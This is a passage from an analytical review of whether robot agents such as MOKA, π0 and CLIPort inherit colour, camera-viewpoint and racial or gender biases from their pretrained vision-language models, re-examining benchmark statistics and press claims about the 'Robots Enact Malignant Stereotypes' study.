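The models' colour names also depended on which object had the colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues rendered 3D objects, including cubes, mugs, sofas and teddy bears, in the same 957 colours. InternVL3 added a modifier such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers about sofas but only 6.4% of those about cubes. Qwen2.5 used the shared terms in 55% of its answers about plain squares and 90% of those about objects. Shading on the 3D objects might explain part of the difference between squares and objects, but it is less likely to explain such a large difference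 between sofas and cubes.

Some of this variation comes from the language model. Four versions of InternVL have the same vision encoder but language models of different sizes. Their use of the shared terms was 73% with 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. "Brown" made up 10% of the answers from the smallest model and 3% of those from the 8-billion-parameter model. Changing only the language model can therefore change how the agent describes colours.

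In MOKA, such differences could add to the mismatch between the VLM's colour words and the detector's. The robot might then show a colour bias even if its VLM located objects of every colour equally well.

### Answers that change with colour

A more direct test is to change the colours in a picture and ask a question whose answer does not depend on them. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 493 pictures, making nine versions of each by shifting the hue (a colour's position on the colour wheel). Some versions changed the whole picture, and others changed only the object the question was about or the largest area unrelated to the question. A VLM counted as robust on a picture if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

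Across 32 VLMs, the proportion of pictures that met this standard ranged from 38.7% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 86.2% for one with 78 billion. GPT-4o, which *RoboView-Bias* used in some of its agents, scored 46.2%. Its score rose to 69.9% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

These scores make the effect of colour look larger than it is. A VLM with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 60% of the time. A VLM that could not answer the question for the original picture would also count as not robust. The low scores therefore reflect general weakness as well as sensitivity to colour, much as the bias coefficient does for robots. They also do not show which colours the VLMs handled best.

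Ide and colleagues found that coloured text made some VLMs judge sentences more positively or more negatively. They wrote short sentences containing both positive and negative words, then coloured one kind or the other without changing the meaning. They scored a positive judgement as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Compared with all-black text, the largest shifts in Qwen2-VL-7B's average score were +0.42, when the positive words were green or blue, and −0.48, when the negative words were red. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was 0.90 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.52 for IDEFICS2-8B, but only 0.04 and 0.12 for the two versions of LLaVA.

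These figures are the largest shifts among 36 combinations of word type, colour and intensity, so chance will have inflated them somewhat. They also do not show that the VLMs associate green with good and red with bad, because the VLMs could be giving more weight to any word that stands out from black text. That would make them more positive when the positive words are coloured and more negative when the negative words are.

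Ide and colleagues looked for an association with particular colours by measuring how CLIP's features changed with the hue of a word. Green moved the features towards "good" and blue moved them away from it. That fits the effect of green on Qwen2-VL-7B, but not the effect of blue.

The most obvious risk from coloured text is to robots that read labels and signs. A robot that sorts packages by their warnings, for example, could give too much weight to coloured words. The result is less relevant to tasks without text, such as picking up a coloured block.

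If VLMs had a general preference for red, it should also appear when colour only marks what the question is about. Faure and colleagues tested this with 2,000 questions about the two people in their film clips, one in a red box and the other in a blue one. They swapped the colours while asking about the same person, and kept the clip and the answer options the same. The results for the four VLMs they tested were:

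| VLM | Correct with blue box | Correct with red box | Red minus blue, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.70% | 67.25% | −0.45 (−1.58 to 0.65) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.65% | 58.65% | 0.00 (−1.50 to 1.50) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.90% | 50.00% | +2.10 (0.30 to 4.04) |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.65% | 49.70% | −1.95 (−5.12 to 0.99) |

The four VLMs have no common preference for red. Only Gemma-4-E4B's interval excludes zero, and this is weak evidence that Gemma has a colour preference. Even if none of the models had one, the chance of at least one interval excluding zero would be nearly one in five.

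Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Swapping the colours changed between 7.7% and 22.5% of them, depending on the VLM. Faure and colleagues had turned off the randomness in how the VLMs generate answers, so the changes were not ordinary variation between attempts. They could have come from the colours of the boxes or from the wording of the question, which had to change from "blue" to "red". The changes mostly cancelled out, so a VLM can be sensitive to colour without preferring one.

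An agent that draws marks on its camera image before it queries the VLM, as MOKA does, could be unstable in the same way. Developers could check for this by repeating a query with the marks in different colours.

### Saturated and grey objects

To support the claim about robots, a VLM would have to do better with saturated objects than with grey ones on a task where colour does not matter. The closest result comes from Gomez-Villa and colleagues, who also tested their VLMs on a classic set of 330 colour samples. On 111 highly saturated, typical examples of basic colours, the VLMs agreed with human colour names 82.7% to 100% of the time. On the full set, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming 63.7% to 83.1% of the time. Every VLM scored 15 to 24 percentage points lower on the full set.

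This doesn't necessarily show a preference for saturated colours, because the 111 samples are also the most typical examples of their colours and the ones whose names people agree on most. A VLM that had learned how people use colour words would do better on them too. The standard of comparison also changed, from human answers to computer models. Finally, naming a colour is a different task from locating an object that has it, so a VLM that is uncertain whether to call a block "grey" or "beige" may still locate it accurately.

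The recoloured pictures in *ColorBench* do not show how saturation affects VLMs, because shifting the hue leaves saturation unchanged. A vivid red block becomes a vivid green one, and a grey block stays grey. Liang and colleagues also converted pictures to greyscale, which does remove saturation. Accuracy fell on most tasks, but the questions in this part of the benchmark were about colour, so a person would also do worse on them in greyscale. On tasks with colour illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour can mislead, most of the VLMs did better in greyscale. The red and blue boxes in *ActionLens* do not show the effect of saturation either, because both colours are saturated.

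Researchers could easily test a VLM's colour bias directly by rendering one block in many colours, keeping its contrast with the table constant, and asking the VLM to point to it. They could then compare the difference in the VLM's accuracy between saturated and grey blocks with the robot's colour gap. Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o are the obvious models to start with, since *RoboView-Bias* built agents on both.

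Without such a test, the best evidence that VLMs prefer saturated colours comes from the robots built on them. It would be circular to infer a VLM's preference from a robot's behaviour and then use that preference to explain the same behaviour.

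## Colour and viewpoint bias in robot agents

The evidence for premise (2), that the robot agent has the bias, comes mainly from *RoboView-Bias*, the September 2025 benchmark behind the claim about strongly coloured objects. All the agents it tested did worse on grey and white blocks and were sensitive to camera position. Tests on newer robots support the camera finding, but the evidence about colour is more mixed. MOKA's success seems to depend heavily on the colour of the block, but π0's bias coefficient for colour is no higher than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues did not test any VLM on its own with the same pictures, so they could not establish where the agents' preferences came from.

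### The benchmark

Each trial takes place in a simulator, where a robot arm has to grasp a small block in a scene that also contains a yellow box. Liu and colleagues used only this task because even a single task allows a huge number of variations, and because some agents might simply be better at particular tasks. They varied four visual factors:

- the block's colour, using 141 named colours from the HTML standard
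- the camera pose, using 21 positions in three rings that look down on the workspace
- small camera rotations of up to 6°, sideways or up and down
- the camera's distance, in eight steps back from its original position

The researchers varied one factor at a time and kept the others at their default values. So that the results would not depend on one arrangement of the scene, they repeated the tests with four starting positions for the block, four block shapes and three wordings of the command. They also changed these one at a time, which gives nine contexts. The benchmark has 2,127 task instances, and each agent attempted each instance five times.

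In the visibility checks, the blocks looked flat from some of the early camera positions, so the researchers adjusted the camera until the blocks looked solid.

The researchers ran MOKA and SimpleAgent with both Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned π0 on 350 demonstrations of their own, starting from a public version that had already been trained further on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. π0 received images from two cameras, one on the gripper and one above the table to the left.

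### How the two coefficients work

Liu and colleagues calculate the bias coefficient (the standard deviation of success divided by its mean) separately in each context and then average the results. Suppose that an agent attempts to grasp red, green and grey blocks in two contexts, with five runs for each colour (the numbers are invented):

| | Red | Green | Grey | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
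|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 16.3 points | 27% |
| Context 2 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 16.3 points | 82% |

The agent's bias coefficient for colour is about 54%, the average of 27% in the first context and 82% in the second. The gap between red and grey is 40 points in both contexts, but the coefficient is three times as high in the second because the agent succeeds less often there.

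The interaction coefficient measures how much the bias from one factor varies when a second factor changes. For the effect of camera pose on colour bias, the researchers calculate a colour coefficient for each pose, then divide the standard deviation of those coefficients by their mean. If the two contexts in the table were two camera poses, the colour coefficients of 27% and 82% would have a standard deviation of 27 points and a mean of 54%, so the interaction coefficient would be 50%. This seemingly strong interaction would appear even though moving the camera made the task harder without changing the gap between red and grey.

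### Results for the five agents

Each cell in this table gives the average success rate, followed by the bias coefficient, both as percentages.

| Factor | MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | MOKA with GPT-4o | SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max | SimpleAgent with GPT-4o | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22.92 / 139.25 | 23.92 / 134.54 | 47.83 / 107.25 | 23.00 / 137.23 | 53.87 / 37.63 |
| Camera pose | 38.10 / 91.68 | 68.23 / 40.28 | 38.10 / 96.40 | 1.56 / 175.11 | 30.22 / 84.87 |
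| Small rotations | 56.16 / 49.20 | 71.72 / 28.38 | 12.93 / 197.23 | 0.00 / undefined | 57.78 / 36.81 |
| Distance | 68.89 / 35.16 | 70.51 / 28.67 | 34.55 / 92.61 | 1.41 / 178.12 | 44.24 / 52.90 |

Liu and colleagues grouped the 141 colours into categories and found that every agent succeeded less often with grey, white and other weakly coloured blocks, and generally more often with strongly coloured ones such as red. They report no statistical test of the difference.

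The average success rates suggest that colour has a large effect on MOKA. With GPT-4o as its VLM, MOKA succeeded in about 71% of trials when the camera only rotated slightly or moved back and the block kept its default colour (red in the researchers' example). It succeeded in 24% when the camera stayed at its default and the researchers varied the block's colour across all 141 options. Small camera movements sometimes help an agent, but they are unlikely to account for a difference of 47 points. π0 succeeded in 58% of trials with small rotations and 54% across the colours, so changing the colour apparently had little effect on its average success rate.

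The researchers conclude that camera viewpoint is the most influential factor. The table supports this for π0, but both versions of MOKA have a higher coefficient for colour than for any camera factor. A second experiment fits the conclusion better. It varied colour and camera pose together, and the coefficients averaged 125.25% for pose and 113.93% for colour. But only MOKA had a clearly higher coefficient for pose. SimpleAgent's two coefficients were almost identical, and π0's was slightly higher for colour.

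Any such ranking also depends on how much each factor varies. Moving the camera to 21 positions around the workspace changes the picture far more than rotating it by 6°, and it is not obvious how large a change in colour would match either.

### How much bias chance would produce

An agent with no colour bias would still get a bias coefficient above zero. With five runs per instance, its success rate for each colour can only be a multiple of 20%, and the rates will differ between colours by chance. The paper doesn't report how large a coefficient chance alone would produce, but its published figures are enough to estimate it.

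Assume that the true success rate p is the same for every colour and every context, and that the five runs are independent. The standard deviation of the observed rate is then √(p(1 − p)/5), and dividing by p gives the coefficient that chance would produce:

√((1 − p)/(5p))

For π0 in the colour test, p is 0.5387. The standard deviation is 0.223, and the coefficient is 0.223/0.5387, or about 41%. The reported coefficient is 37.63%. The same calculation for the other agents, leaving out SimpleAgent with GPT-4o because it so rarely succeeded, gives:

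| Agent | Colour, reported | Colour, by chance | Camera pose, reported | Camera pose, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | 139.25% | 82% | 91.68% | 57% |
| MOKA with GPT-4o | 134.54% | 80% | 40.28% | 31% |
| SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max | 107.25% | 47% | 96.40% | 57% |
| π0 | 37.63% | 41% | 84.87% | 68% |

π0's coefficients for small rotations and distance are also close to what chance would produce, at 36.81% against 38% and 52.90% against 50%. Camera pose is the only factor on which π0 scores well above chance. The comparison between agents is misleading too. Liu and colleagues describe π0 as far more robust to colour than the VLM-driven agents, but MOKA would have scored about twice as high as π0 even if neither had any colour bias, because it succeeded less often.

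The first assumption is probably false, because some shapes and positions must be harder than others. If MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max succeeded in 40% of trials in half the contexts and 6% in the other half, chance alone would give a coefficient of about 116%, rather than the 82% in the table. Part of MOKA's excess over chance may therefore come from difficult contexts rather than difficult colours. The comparison with MOKA's success in the camera tests is better evidence because it doesn't use the coefficient.

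The runs may not be independent either. If the simulator used the same five random seeds for every colour, a lucky seed would help all the colours, and they would differ less than the formula predicts. A context in which π0 never succeeded would also lower its average coefficient, because the researchers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the coefficient for that context zero. Either effect could explain why π0 scored below the chance figure, and both mean that a low coefficient does not prove that π0 has no colour bias.

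Other researchers recommend far more trials for comparisons of this kind. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation benchmark, warns that a success rate near 50% from ten trials is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers need about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish between success rates of 60% and 70%. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, but the second still has an 11% chance of being better.

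The averages for groups of colours are more reliable because they pool many trials. Each colour has 45 runs, five in each of nine contexts, so a group of ten colours has 450. At π0's success rate, the standard error for the group would be about 2 percentage points, or about 5 if the five runs of an instance always succeeded or failed together. A large gap between grey and saturated blocks could therefore be real even though the coefficient for individual colours is no higher than chance.

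Repeating trials with the same few greys on the same simple blocks would add little evidence that such a gap holds for grey objects in general. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point about tests on unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials.

### Does viewpoint amplify colour bias?

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested combinations of block colour and camera pose, running each combination ten times with everything else fixed. The interaction coefficient for the effect of pose on colour bias averaged 57.06%, compared with 29.50% for the effect of colour on pose bias. They conclude that camera pose strongly amplifies colour bias and that colour has a weaker effect on pose bias.

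| Agent | Effect of pose on colour bias | Effect of colour on pose bias |
|---|---|---|
| MOKA | 42.39% | 50.96% |
| SimpleAgent | 70.48% | 18.17% |
| π0 | 58.32% | 19.37% |
| Average | 57.06% | 29.50% |

MOKA has the opposite pattern to the average, so the asymmetry comes entirely from SimpleAgent and π0. The asymmetry also has a simpler explanation, since an agent unaffected by colour would show it if it succeeded in 60% of trials from half of the camera poses and 5% from the other half. With ten runs per combination, chance would give this agent a colour coefficient of about 26% from the good poses and 138% from the bad ones. Its interaction coefficient for the effect of pose on colour bias would be 68%, higher than the reported average. The reverse coefficient would be low, because its sensitivity to pose would be about the same for every colour.

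Real differences between the poses could thus produce the whole asymmetry, even if the camera never changed how an agent responds to colour. The researchers' heatmaps fit this explanation, because success varied more clearly between poses than between colours. A fairer test would measure the percentage-point gap in success between saturated and grey blocks for each pose, excluding poses from which the agent nearly always fails.

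The heatmaps are good evidence that viewpoint matters, because each pose was tested with many colours. The paper also reports that every agent failed completely from some viewpoints, but this is weaker evidence. At π0's average success rate of 30%, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, so we would expect three or four of the 21 poses to fail completely by chance alone.

### Where MOKA's colour bias arises

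MOKA had the highest colour coefficient of the three agents when each used its standard VLM, so Liu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the system. They began with the VLM's first reply, which names the object to pick up. The VLM described the same block in different ways, such as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block". Three words, "cube", "cylinder" and "object", made up over 75% of its shape descriptions.

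These differences matter because GroundedSAM has to find the object from the VLM's description. "Red block" identifies the block clearly, whereas "geometric object" could also describe the yellow box. If the VLM is more likely to mention vivid colours, GroundedSAM will get more useful descriptions of saturated blocks than of grey ones. The researchers did not measure whether this happens, but the VLM often used the word "grey", so it doesn't simply leave that colour out.

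The VLM and Grounding DINO, the detector in GroundedSAM, also disagreed about colour words in 17.78% of cases. The researchers counted a disagreement whenever the name of a similar colour raised the detector's confidence by more than 0.03. The detector may still have found the block with the original word in these cases, and the researchers do not report how often MOKA failed in them. The disagreement is a plausible cause of MOKA's colour bias, but the researchers have not shown how much of the bias it explains.

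Comparing MOKA with SimpleAgent gives another reason to suspect the parts outside the VLM. Both ran on Qwen-VL-Max, but SimpleAgent succeeded in 48% of trials in the colour test and MOKA in only 23%. MOKA did much better with small camera rotations (56% compared with 13%), so it is not a weaker agent overall. Apparently Qwen-VL-Max provides enough information to grasp many of the blocks that MOKA fails on. The paper's remedy, which rewrites the command to describe the object more precisely, also helped MOKA more than it helped the other two agents.

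A direct test would be to give GroundedSAM an accurate, human-written description of each block instead of the VLM's. If MOKA still did worse on grey blocks, the detector or a later module would be responsible. If the difference disappeared, the VLM's descriptions would be the cause, and the bias could count as inherited.

### Do the results support inheritance?

The evidence for inheritance is stronger for SimpleAgent than for MOKA. Liu and colleagues designed SimpleAgent to expose the VLM's own biases, and no other part of it learned from images. With Qwen-VL-Max, its colour coefficient is more than twice the value expected by chance. The VLM is the most likely source of any difference that doesn't come from the scenes, although the grey blocks may have been harder to see.

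Replacing Qwen-VL-Max with GPT-4o in MOKA affected viewpoint bias much more than colour bias. The coefficient for camera pose fell from 91.68% to 40.28%, and success rose from 38% to 68%. The coefficient fell by much more than the chance figure did, so the choice of VLM seems to affect how well MOKA handles different viewpoints. For colour, the coefficient fell only from 139.25% to 134.54%, and success rose by one percentage point.

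The small change in colour bias has two obvious explanations. The two VLMs may have similar colour preferences, in which case MOKA could have inherited its bias from either. Or the bias may arise mainly in GroundedSAM, which both versions of MOKA share. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, although SimpleAgent's better results with Qwen-VL-Max favour the second.

Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to inheritance as an explanation for π0's biases. The fine-tuning demonstrations probably contained only red blocks, so π0 may do well on red because it was trained on red blocks. They also used a single camera arrangement, so π0 would have performed poorly from an unfamiliar camera pose whatever its backbone had learned from the web. Its earlier robot training was more varied, but 10,000 updates on one arrangement could easily have made it depend on that arrangement.

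Liu and colleagues did not compare π0 with a policy that lacks a VLM. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Colosseum V2*, though not for individual colours. They trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller policy with no VLM, on 28 simulated tasks. ACT's image network was not pretrained on web data. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task with no visual changes. The researchers then tested the policies while changing one thing at a time, including the colour or texture of an object, the lighting, the background and the camera pose. They ran 200 trials for each change on each task.

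The visual changes lowered ACT's success by an average of 28.57 points on one-arm tasks and 29.06 points on two-arm tasks, while π0.5 lost only 7.73 and 9.86 points. ACT is not built on a VLM, so a policy can be very sensitive to visual changes without inheriting anything from one. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 was more robust because of its web pretraining and larger vision encoder (about 400 million parameters, compared with ACT's 11 million). If they are right, a VLM backbone reduces a robot's visual biases overall, even if it also passes on some of its own.

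The size of the difference is uncertain because π0.5 started with a lower success rate, which left less room for it to fall. Without any changes, π0.5 averaged 21.2% on one-arm tasks and 12.6% on two-arm tasks, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out tasks on which a policy succeeded less than 10% of the time. Their averages also combine colour with all the other visual changes, so they do not show whether either policy did better on saturated objects.

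Morgan and colleagues also tested whether simulated results carry over to real robots, which Liu and colleagues list as a question for future work. They ran ACT on five tasks with a real arm, under conditions that included a change in the object's colour. Relative to success without any changes, simulated and real results differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. This is encouraging for simulated tests of visual bias, but a colour gap of 10 points in a simulator might not exist on a real arm.

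### Tests on newer robot models

A search found no study that repeats the colour-by-colour test on π0.5 or any other newer VLA. Researchers have studied viewpoint much more, mostly with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, a version that adds changes to the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA, an earlier open VLA, succeeded in only 0.8% of trials when the camera changed, compared with 34.8% when the background changed. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, did far better, but its success rate across four groups of tasks still ranged from 38.7% to 88.3% under camera changes, compared with 86.8% to 97.6% under background changes.

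π0.5 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports these success rates on one group of LIBERO tasks:

| Change to the scene | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Lighting | 98.6% |
| Objects | 97.9% |
| Background | 97.1% |
| Camera | 69.7% |

VLANeXt, another VLA in the same study, succeeded in 95.2% of trials with changed backgrounds and 68.0% with changed cameras. Camera changes also increased the time π0.5 took by a median of 22.5%. In *Homeward* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 84.3% of trials under camera changes on one group of tasks but only 52.7% on a group of longer tasks, where a small early error can make all the later steps fail.

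Together with *RoboView-Bias*, these results make premise (2) fairly secure for viewpoint, but they do not show that the bias came from the VLM. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) attributes most of the drop in performance under visual changes to shifts in how the model represents space. Those shifts could come from a weakness in the original VLM or from fine-tuning on too few camera positions.

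Newer results on colour differ depending on what is recoloured. In *RawVLA* (2026), shifting the colours of the whole picture hardly affected π0.5. Its average success on LIBERO was 97.05% with the original colours and 96.56% with moderate shifts, and some stronger shifts gave slightly higher success than the original. *Homeward* tests camera pictures in which software redraws the robot's arm, sometimes in the wrong colours. On the longer tasks, the largest colour error lowered π0.5's success from 94.0% to 88.3% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 72.3% to 57.3%, but did not lower π0's.

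Neither of these tests changes the colour of a single object, and shifting all the colours together largely preserves the contrast between an object and the table. π0.5 also scored so close to 100% on LIBERO that a modest weakness on some colours might not have shown up. *The Colosseum* (2024), the predecessor of *Colosseum V2*, changed the target object's colour, and this was among the three most damaging changes for the five robot models it covers. Those models are older than current VLAs, and the result doesn't show which colours were hardest.

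In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured a different colour bias, a robot's tendency to choose objects by colour rather than type. They fine-tuned six robot models on 300 demonstrations in which each type of object had its own colour. For example, every star was blue and every cup was red. Then they gave the robot an impossible command, such as "grasp the blue cup", in a scene with only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star counted as following the colour, and reaching for the cup as following the object type. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the robot's actions from videos of the trials.

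All six models chose by colour more often than by object type. Each model's score is the number of choices by colour minus the number by object type, divided by the sum of the two. π0.5 had the highest score, 57.3%, which means it chose by colour in about 79% of the trials where it chose by either colour or object type. π0 scored 42.1% (about 71% of such trials), and OpenVLA-OFT had the lowest score, 17.5% (about 59%).

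These results would be surprising if robots simply inherited the balance between colour and shape from their VLMs. When Allen and colleagues tested how VLMs generalise from examples, the VLMs moderately preferred shape. The tasks differ, because a robot's command names the colour explicitly and fine-tuning taught the robots that either cue would work. Still, the difference in results suggests that a robot's preference between two cues may not match its VLM's, particularly after training in which both cues worked equally well.

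One of the six models, Genie-Envisioner, is built on a video model instead of a VLM. It also favoured colour over object type, with a score of 22.2%, close to the 22.8% of the VLA GR00T-N1.7. So a preference for colour does not require a VLM backbone. Qi and colleagues suggest that vision encoders pick up colour especially reliably and that large training datasets encourage models to use it as a shortcut, but they did not test either idea. They also used only red, yellow, blue, orange, green and black objects, so their experiment can't show whether the robots would handle a grey cup worse than a red one.

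## Social stereotypes in robots that use a pretrained model unchanged

Inheritance is easiest to establish when robot training leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and the bias concerns something the robot's demonstrations never covered. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) came close to meeting both conditions. They gave a simulated robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The robot packed women's faces less often than men's, and the wording of the command affected which groups it favoured. This is better evidence for inheritance than the colour results, but the researchers did not report testing the pretrained model on its own, and some of the study's most widely quoted figures are among its weakest.

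### From a similarity score to a grasp

The robot ran CLIPort (Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, 2021), a policy that relies on OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP matches images with text, and many VLMs use it as their vision encoder. It cannot write text, so it isn't a VLM in the strict sense.

CLIP turns a picture into a vector v and a phrase into a vector g. It scores how well they match by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products:

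s = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ

A single score for the whole picture doesn't show where a robot should reach, so CLIPort keeps CLIP's image features as a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges the grid in steps. At three of these steps, it multiplies the features at every location by a compressed version of the command's vector. A second network, which has no pretraining, processes the colour and depth images. CLIPort combines the two networks to produce a map with a score for every pixel, and the gripper picks up whatever is at the highest-scoring pixel.

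CLIP's weights never change, but the second network and the layers that enlarge the grid learn from demonstrations. Training raises the score of the pixel the demonstrator chose. The trained layers determine how much each CLIP feature counts, so CLIP doesn't directly determine the grasp. In this respect, CLIPort is more like a VLA with a frozen backbone than like MOKA, whose VLM selects the grasp point itself.

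Choosing the highest score can also magnify a small preference. If one face always scores 1% higher than another, the robot will pick it up first every time. The size of the robot's bias therefore doesn't show how strong the preference in CLIP is.

### Which faces the robot packed

Hundt and colleagues used photographs of 597 people who had classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White, and as male or female. In each trial, the researchers placed two blocks at random positions, each showing a face from a different group. The robot could take up to three actions, so it could pack one block, both or neither. The 62 commands included terms for occupations, races, religions and colours, moral judgements and insults, as well as the neutral "pack the block in the brown box". The researchers ran all 1.3 million trials in a simulator.

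| Group | Packed, all commands | Left in place, "person" command |
|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 49.1% | 16.0% |
| White men | 49.0% | 18.3% |
| Latino men | 48.6% | 17.6% |
| Black men | 46.5% | 21.1% |
| White women | 44.5% | 20.6% |
| Asian women | 43.5% | 23.6% |
| Latina women | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| Black women | 37.5% | 33.5% |

The researchers count any statistically significant difference between groups as a "malignant stereotype", and they found one in 27 of the 28 pairs. With so many trials, even very small differences can be statistically significant, such as the 0.45 percentage points between White and Latino men. The trials also reused the same photographs, with only 52 to 104 people in each group, so the smallest differences may come from these particular pictures. The gap of more than 11 points between Black women and White men is much harder to dismiss.

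### Checking the press figures

Most people who know of the experiment probably know it from the news. Georgia Tech's press release, *Flawed AI Makes Robots Racist, Sexist* (2022), said that the robot selected men 8% more, identified Black men as criminals and Latino men as janitors 10% more than white men, and tended to identify women as homemakers "over white men". TRT World repeated these claims unchanged.

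The 8% figure fits the "person" command, for which the robot left 26.3% of the women's blocks in place and 18.3% of the men's, a gap of 8 percentage points. Across all commands, the gap was 7.2 points.

To check the other claims, we need to know how the rates changed with the command. For each command, Hundt and colleagues divided each group's packing rate by the rate for White men, who therefore always score 100:

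| Group | "block" | "person" | "criminal" | "doctor" | "homemaker" | "janitor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 104 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| Black men | 97 | 88 | 106 | 94 | 99 | 95 |
| Latino men | 99 | 94 | 99 | 99 | 104 | 104 |
| White women | 96 | 79 | 89 | 84 | 92 | 72 |
| Asian women | 92 | 76 | 103 | 83 | 93 | 76 |
| Black women | 80 | 69 | 81 | 78 | 100 | 71 |
| Latina women | 87 | 73 | 81 | 80 | 97 | 66 |

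When told to pack the "criminal", the robot packed Black men 6% more often than White men, though the press release gives this figure as 10%. For "janitor", it packed Latino men 4% more often than White men. The paper instead compares each group's rate with the same group's rate for "person", and describes both increases as about 10%. Neither result is statistically significant in the paper's table (p = 0.10 and p = 0.11). The "criminal" score also rose more for Asian women than for Black men, which matches no familiar stereotype and suggests that much of the variation is noise.

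The press release's claim about homemakers is wrong as worded, because no group of women was packed more often than White men. But the rise in some women's scores from "block" to "homemaker" is the strongest result in the table. Black women's score rose from 80 to 100 and Latina women's from 87 to 97, and both increases are significant. White and Asian women's scores hardly changed.

The robot packed women less often than men for "doctor", as the press release says. This could simply reflect a general tendency to pack women less, because every group of women scored higher for "doctor" than for "person". But all four groups of women scored lower for "doctor" than for "block". Whether the robot associated doctors with men therefore depends on which command is treated as neutral.

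### Did the preferences come from CLIP?

Hundt and colleagues consider their results "definitive evidence" that CLIP contains injustice that can pass to robots, but the evidence for this is uneven. The robot packed blocks showing Black women 20% less often than blocks showing White men, even when the command mentioned only a block. This gap may not come from CLIP, because something about the photographs, such as the contrast between hair and background, might have made some blocks harder for the trained layers to detect.

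Visibility can't explain the shift for "homemaker", because the photographs were the same and only the word changed. The robot's demonstrations are also an unlikely source, since their commands were about things like colours, shapes and household objects. The most likely source is CLIP, the only part of the system trained on large numbers of captioned pictures of people.

The preference might also come from CLIP and the robot training together. The word "homemaker" probably never appeared in the data used to train the robot's added layers, and CLIP may represent it much like the names of household products. If those layers had learned to respond to certain colours or shapes when a command named such a product, the robot might favour some faces by accident.

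Researchers could help to settle this by using CLIP alone to score the same 597 photographs against "block" and "homemaker", then checking whether Black women's scores rose relative to White men's when the word changed from "block" to "homemaker". If they did, and the pattern across the other groups and commands also matched the robot's, inheritance would be very likely. If they did not, the trained layers would be the more likely cause. Hundt and colleagues report no such comparison. They rely instead on an earlier audit by Abeba Birhane and others, which found stereotypes and slurs in a large dataset that other developers had filtered using CLIP. The audit makes a bias in CLIP plausible but does not show that CLIP has the same preferences as the robot.

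Shridhar and colleagues had already built a version of the robot that could serve as a second control. It replaced CLIP with an image network trained on labelled photographs and a separate language model. If its preferences among faces had differed from CLIPort's, that would have suggested CLIP was the cause. After 1,000 demonstrations, it scored 56.1 out of 100 at packing unfamiliar household objects in sequence, compared with 71.9 for CLIPort trained on the same task, so it was competent enough for a test with faces to be informative. Despite its name, the "CLIP-only" version they also tested still had layers trained on demonstrations, and they measured only how well it did its tasks.

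### Commands with no correct answer

A passport-style photograph doesn't show whether someone is a doctor, so a command to pack "the doctor" has no correct answer, which makes it a sensitive test of preference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's preference adds 0.2 to the score of any block with a man's face. This would never change the choice when the command is to pack the yellow block and that block leads by 3 points, but it would decide every trial in which two blocks fit the command equally well.

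A robot can therefore do well on ordinary tasks and still have strong social biases. Qi and colleagues' impossible commands worked similarly for colour. However, such tests don't show how often a bias would matter in practice. Hundt and colleagues give two examples where it could: a child asks a toy robot for the "doctor" doll, and a warehouse robot handles products with faces on the packaging. If the warehouse robot often failed to pick up boxes showing Black women, those products could become more expensive to ship.

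### Should the robot refuse?

The researchers think the robot should not choose a face at all. Hundt told Georgia Tech that when a robot is asked to pack the criminal, "a well-designed system would refuse to do anything". The paper suggests that the robot could make an emergency stop and direct the user to a lesson on why appearance doesn't reveal character. It also recommends that developers pause, rework or abandon robot learning projects if the robots act out stereotypes.

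On average, the robot packed neither block in 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues count these trials as successful refusals, but most were probably failed attempts, because CLIPort always acts on the highest-scoring pixel and cannot decline a command. Hundt and colleagues also point out that a robot with its power cut would score 100%, but that robot would fail every legitimate command too. A better measure would reward a robot both for refusing commands that have no answer and for carrying out those that do.

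The boundary between the two isn't always clear. A doll with a stethoscope is a reasonable choice for "the doctor", but a photograph of a face is not. Hundt and colleagues accept that the correct behaviour is an open question and want affected communities to help answer it. Refusal also doesn't remove the underlying preference, which could still affect harmless-seeming commands that the robot doesn't refuse, such as "pack the block".

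### Robots driven by language models

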